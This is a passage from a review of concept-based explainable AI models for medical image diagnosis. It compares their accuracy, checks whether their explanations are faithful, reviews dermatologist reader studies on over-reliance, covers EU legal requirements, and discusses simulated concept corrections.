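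MedCORE (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) uses five criteria per dataset, such as "asymmetry" and "border irregularity" for skin lesions, and no concept labels for individual images. Each criterion has a learned query that attends to the patch tokens of a frozen BiomedCLIP. The resulting vectors exchange information, and their weighted sum gives the diagnosis. The model gives a criterion less weight if it estimates that the criterion's evidence is unreliable.

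A loss links each vector to a named criterion by pulling it towards a fixed description, which for the border might be "irregular, asymmetric border with notching". It does this for every image, even when the border is smooth, so it separates the border vector from the other four without teaching the model to recognise an irregular border. MedCORE's heat maps and weights may show where a criterion's query attended and how much the result counted, but not whether the lesion has the property described.

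### Accuracy, localisation and images from other hospitals

The table compares three of the systems with networks that don't use concepts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

| System and dataset | Measure | With concepts | Without |
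|---|---|---|---|
| MedCBR, BUS-BRA (breast ultrasound) | AUROC | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| MedCBR, CBIS-DDSM (mammograms) | AUROC | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| MedCORE, ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | Macro-F1 | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| MedCORE, BUSI (breast ultrasound) | Macro-F1 | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| MedCORE, IDRiD (diabetic eye disease) | Macro-F1 | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Tool Bottleneck, Camelyon17 (lymph nodes) | Accuracy | 92.3% | 88.6% |
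| Tool Bottleneck, ISIC 2017 (malignant or benign) | AUROC | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Tool Bottleneck, ISIC 2017 (melanocytic or not) | AUROC | 91.7% | 91.2% |

None of the systems loses much accuracy, and most are slightly more accurate than their comparison networks. MedCBR's lead is smaller than the spread of the plain network's results, and MedCORE's paper reports no spread. The benefit of the tools was clearest with very little data. With four labelled patches from Camelyon17, the Tool Bottleneck reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 57% for the plain network.

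Making the diagnosis depend on the concepts lowered AUROC in Harmanani and colleagues' experiments. A true bottleneck trained with the same reports reached 92.0% on ultrasound and 83.1% on mammograms, 2.2 and 0.9 points below MedCBR. These differences are small for a doctor who wants to be able to correct the model.

MedCBR was also less likely than radiologists to classify a mass as cancer. On ultrasound, it missed 17.5% of cancers and raised a false alarm for 5.7% of benign cases, while radiologists missed 6.1% and raised a false alarm for 24.2%. The paper emphasises MedCBR's lower false-alarm rate, but the missed cancers may matter more.

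UniCon's paper compares it with other concept models and medical vision-language models. UniCon reached an AUROC of 0.903 on Derm7pt, a dermoscopic dataset, and 0.950 on SkinCon. Its lead over the next best model on Derm7pt (0.890) was within the spread of the scores.

UniCon and the models it was compared with did worse on images from a new source. On PH2, a dermoscopic dataset that Wu and colleagues did not use for training, UniCon's AUROC was 0.786 for diagnosis and 0.779 for concepts, down from 0.903 and 0.910 on Derm7pt. Its lead in diagnosis shrank to 0.005, and another model had a slightly higher AUROC for concepts, at 0.785, although the paper presents UniCon as consistently the best.

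A melanoma classifier that learned dermatologists' signs, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), similarly lost its advantage over an ordinary network on images from a new clinic. On test images from the same sources as its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary network. On images from a clinic left out of training, it scored 76.9% and the ordinary network scored 77.1%.

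| System | Concept labels | Localisation | Test at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniCon | Human | Example heat maps | Separate dataset (PH2) |
| MedCBR | Human | Not checked | No |
| MedCORE | None for individual images | Not measured | No |
| Tool Bottleneck | Existing tools | Tools' maps not checked | Unclear |

Camelyon17 comes from five hospitals, two of which supply only validation or test images. Liu and colleagues evaluated their model both on hospitals that supplied training images and on hospitals that did not, but they do not state which group the 92.3% refers to.

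None of the four papers measures whether the concept maps mark the right places. MedCORE could have done so, since IDRiD includes annotations of the haemorrhages and other lesions named in MedCORE's criteria. Removing the step that locates each criterion lowered MedCORE's average macro-F1 by 2.9 points, so the step helps with diagnosis. But a query named "haemorrhage severity" could improve the diagnosis by attending to something other than haemorrhages.

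Chanda and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network to learn the annotated signs, then compared the regions that most influenced its diagnosis with the regions that clinicians had marked. The Dice score for the overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary network. This suggests that the diagnosis as a whole draws on relevant regions, but it doesn't show that the network locates any single sign correctly.

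### When clinicians see the explanations

Accuracy and localisation tests don't show whether an explanation helps a doctor. Heat maps are the most common explanations in this field. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* covers 26 papers on explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and about eight used text with concepts that dermatologists know.

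Chanda and colleagues argue that heat maps encourage confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area of an image will assume that the model used it, although the model may have responded to a ruler or pen mark there. Chanda and colleagues also report that clinicians in an earlier large reader study mostly ignored the explanations.

In one study, 116 clinicians from several countries diagnosed images first without AI support, then with a model's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations. Each explanation listed the signs the model had found and outlined the regions that supported them. The model diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two signs of melanoma, so the listed signs were the actual basis of its diagnosis.

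The 2025 eye-tracking study compared only two conditions, diagnoses alone and diagnoses with explanations. Each of its 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images, half of them showing melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | 2024 study | Eye-tracking study |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy without AI | 66.2% | Not tested |
| With the model's diagnoses | 72.3% | 79.9% |
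| With diagnoses and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Change in trust from explanations | +17.5% | Not measured |
| Change in clinicians' confidence | +12.3% | Not measured |
| Agreement with wrong diagnoses | 63.0% to 67.9% | Not reported |

In the 2024 study, most of the improvement in clinicians' accuracy came from the model's diagnoses. Explanations added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations, while those who rarely used dermoscopy were most accurate with the diagnoses alone.

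In the eye-tracking study, explanations produced a significant gain of 2.8 points, but this is less than half an image per dermatologist over 16 images. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the explanations worked better than in the earlier study because dermatologists saw only the sign the model was most confident about. In the earlier study, they saw every sign it had detected and also had to rate their confidence and trust.

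Some of the gain could also come from seeing the images a second time, because the dermatologists always assessed them with plain diagnoses first and with explanations second. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but that evidence comes from radiology. Giving half the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the two effects.

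The model in the eye-tracking study also produced its diagnosis and its list of melanoma signs through two separate outputs, so it could list signs that had no effect on its diagnosis. Explanations significantly improved accuracy only in this study, where they were less closely tied to the model's answer. A true observation about a lesion can help a dermatologist even if the model did not use it, so better decisions by doctors are not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

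In the 2024 study, clinicians' trust in the model's diagnoses and their confidence in their own rose clearly, but their accuracy hardly changed. Trust was slightly higher when the model's signs overlapped with those the clinician had selected earlier, although the correlation was very weak (0.087). Clinicians trusted the model about equally whether its reported confidence was high (average score 6.95) or low (6.96).

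The most direct measure of over-reliance is how often clinicians agree with the model when it is wrong. In the 2024 study, this rate was 4.8 points higher with explanations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a substantial increase. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists disagreed with the model in 109 of 753 cases without explanations and in 95 with them. They looked at more places on the screen when they disagreed, which suggests that they did not simply accept the model's answer.

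Convincing text could make over-reliance worse. A radiologist scored the explanations of MedCBR and several general vision-language models on 20 cases. One of the general models, Qwen2.5VL, got 100% both for interpreting the ultrasound concepts correctly and for combining them coherently. But it detected only 30% of the cancers and recognised none of the benign cases. Its reasoning followed the guideline, but the findings it reasoned from did not match the images. The MedCBR paper warns that clinicians may trust such narratives too much.

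Both reader studies used convolutional networks and took place outside normal clinical work. The lesions had been biopsied, and in the eye-tracking study at least, readers had no patient history. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that a melanoma system was more accurate than dermatologists in a test with patients at several German centres. The study did not examine explanations or their effect on treatment decisions.

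### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has specific rules on automated decisions, which apply to decisions made solely by automated means. In these studies, a doctor made the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues overstate the regulation's scope when they write that it requires end users to be able to interpret all algorithm-based decisions.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe any form of explanation, such as concepts or heat maps. It also requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on it. An explanation that raises trust without raising accuracy could satisfy the transparency requirement but make the oversight requirement harder to meet.

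### Simulated corrections and real ones

Most evidence that corrections help in medicine comes from programs that copy the recorded label, as in the knee x-ray experiment. In a recent example, Wu and colleagues tested UniCon by replacing up to 18 concepts with their true values, then repeated the test with wrong values.

| Concepts replaced | Accuracy, true values | Accuracy, wrong values |
|---|---|---|
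| 0 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 71.0% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.3% |

Setting the 18 concepts to their true values raised accuracy by 8.8 points, although the main text of the paper gives the gain as up to 7.1. Setting them all to wrong values lowered accuracy by less than two points, as the last column shows. If the diagnosis depended mainly on these concepts, accuracy should have fallen much further. This casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts drive the diagnosis and that the model does not bypass them. The model may have relied on other concepts that the test did not change, or on information that the gate let through.

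It is also unclear which images the test used. The paper attributes the results to PH2, for which it lists 120 test images and five annotated concepts. With 120 images, each image counts for 0.83 percentage points, yet some published accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. Also, 18 is the number of concepts that Wu and colleagues kept for ordinary photographs, not for dermoscopic images like those in PH2.

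Liu and colleagues changed the tools' maps instead of scores, deleting nuclei at random from the maps of lymph node patches. As they deleted more nuclei, the Tool Bottleneck classified more patches as normal. A pathologist who removed a falsely detected nucleus could therefore affect the diagnosis. The test shows that the model depends on the nuclei, but because the deletions were random, it doesn't show that a pathologist's corrections would make the model more accurate.

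None of the medical studies described here had working clinicians correct a model's concepts and receive a new diagnosis. In both reader studies, the clinicians saw the signs but could respond only by giving their own diagnosis. The closest evidence from real people comes from Collins and colleagues, who collected uncertain descriptions of birds from crowdworkers. These descriptions helped less than the official labels.

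Gains from simulated corrections may not carry over to practice, because clinicians often disagree about which signs are present and the simulations don't reflect this. Suppose the 2024 study's model detects only two signs of melanoma, "grey patterns" and "white lines", and therefore diagnoses melanoma. One dermatologist sees no white lines and deletes that sign, which changes the diagnosis to a nevus. Another sees both signs and leaves the diagnosis as it is.

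A dermatologist can also overrule the model without correcting its concepts. To show that correcting concepts is worth the time, a trial would have to compare it with simply overruling the model and with the dermatologist working alone. The clinicians' selections from the first phase of the 2024 study can't replace such a trial. The clinicians chose those signs to support a diagnosis they had already made, so entering them into the model would largely return each clinician's own diagnosis.
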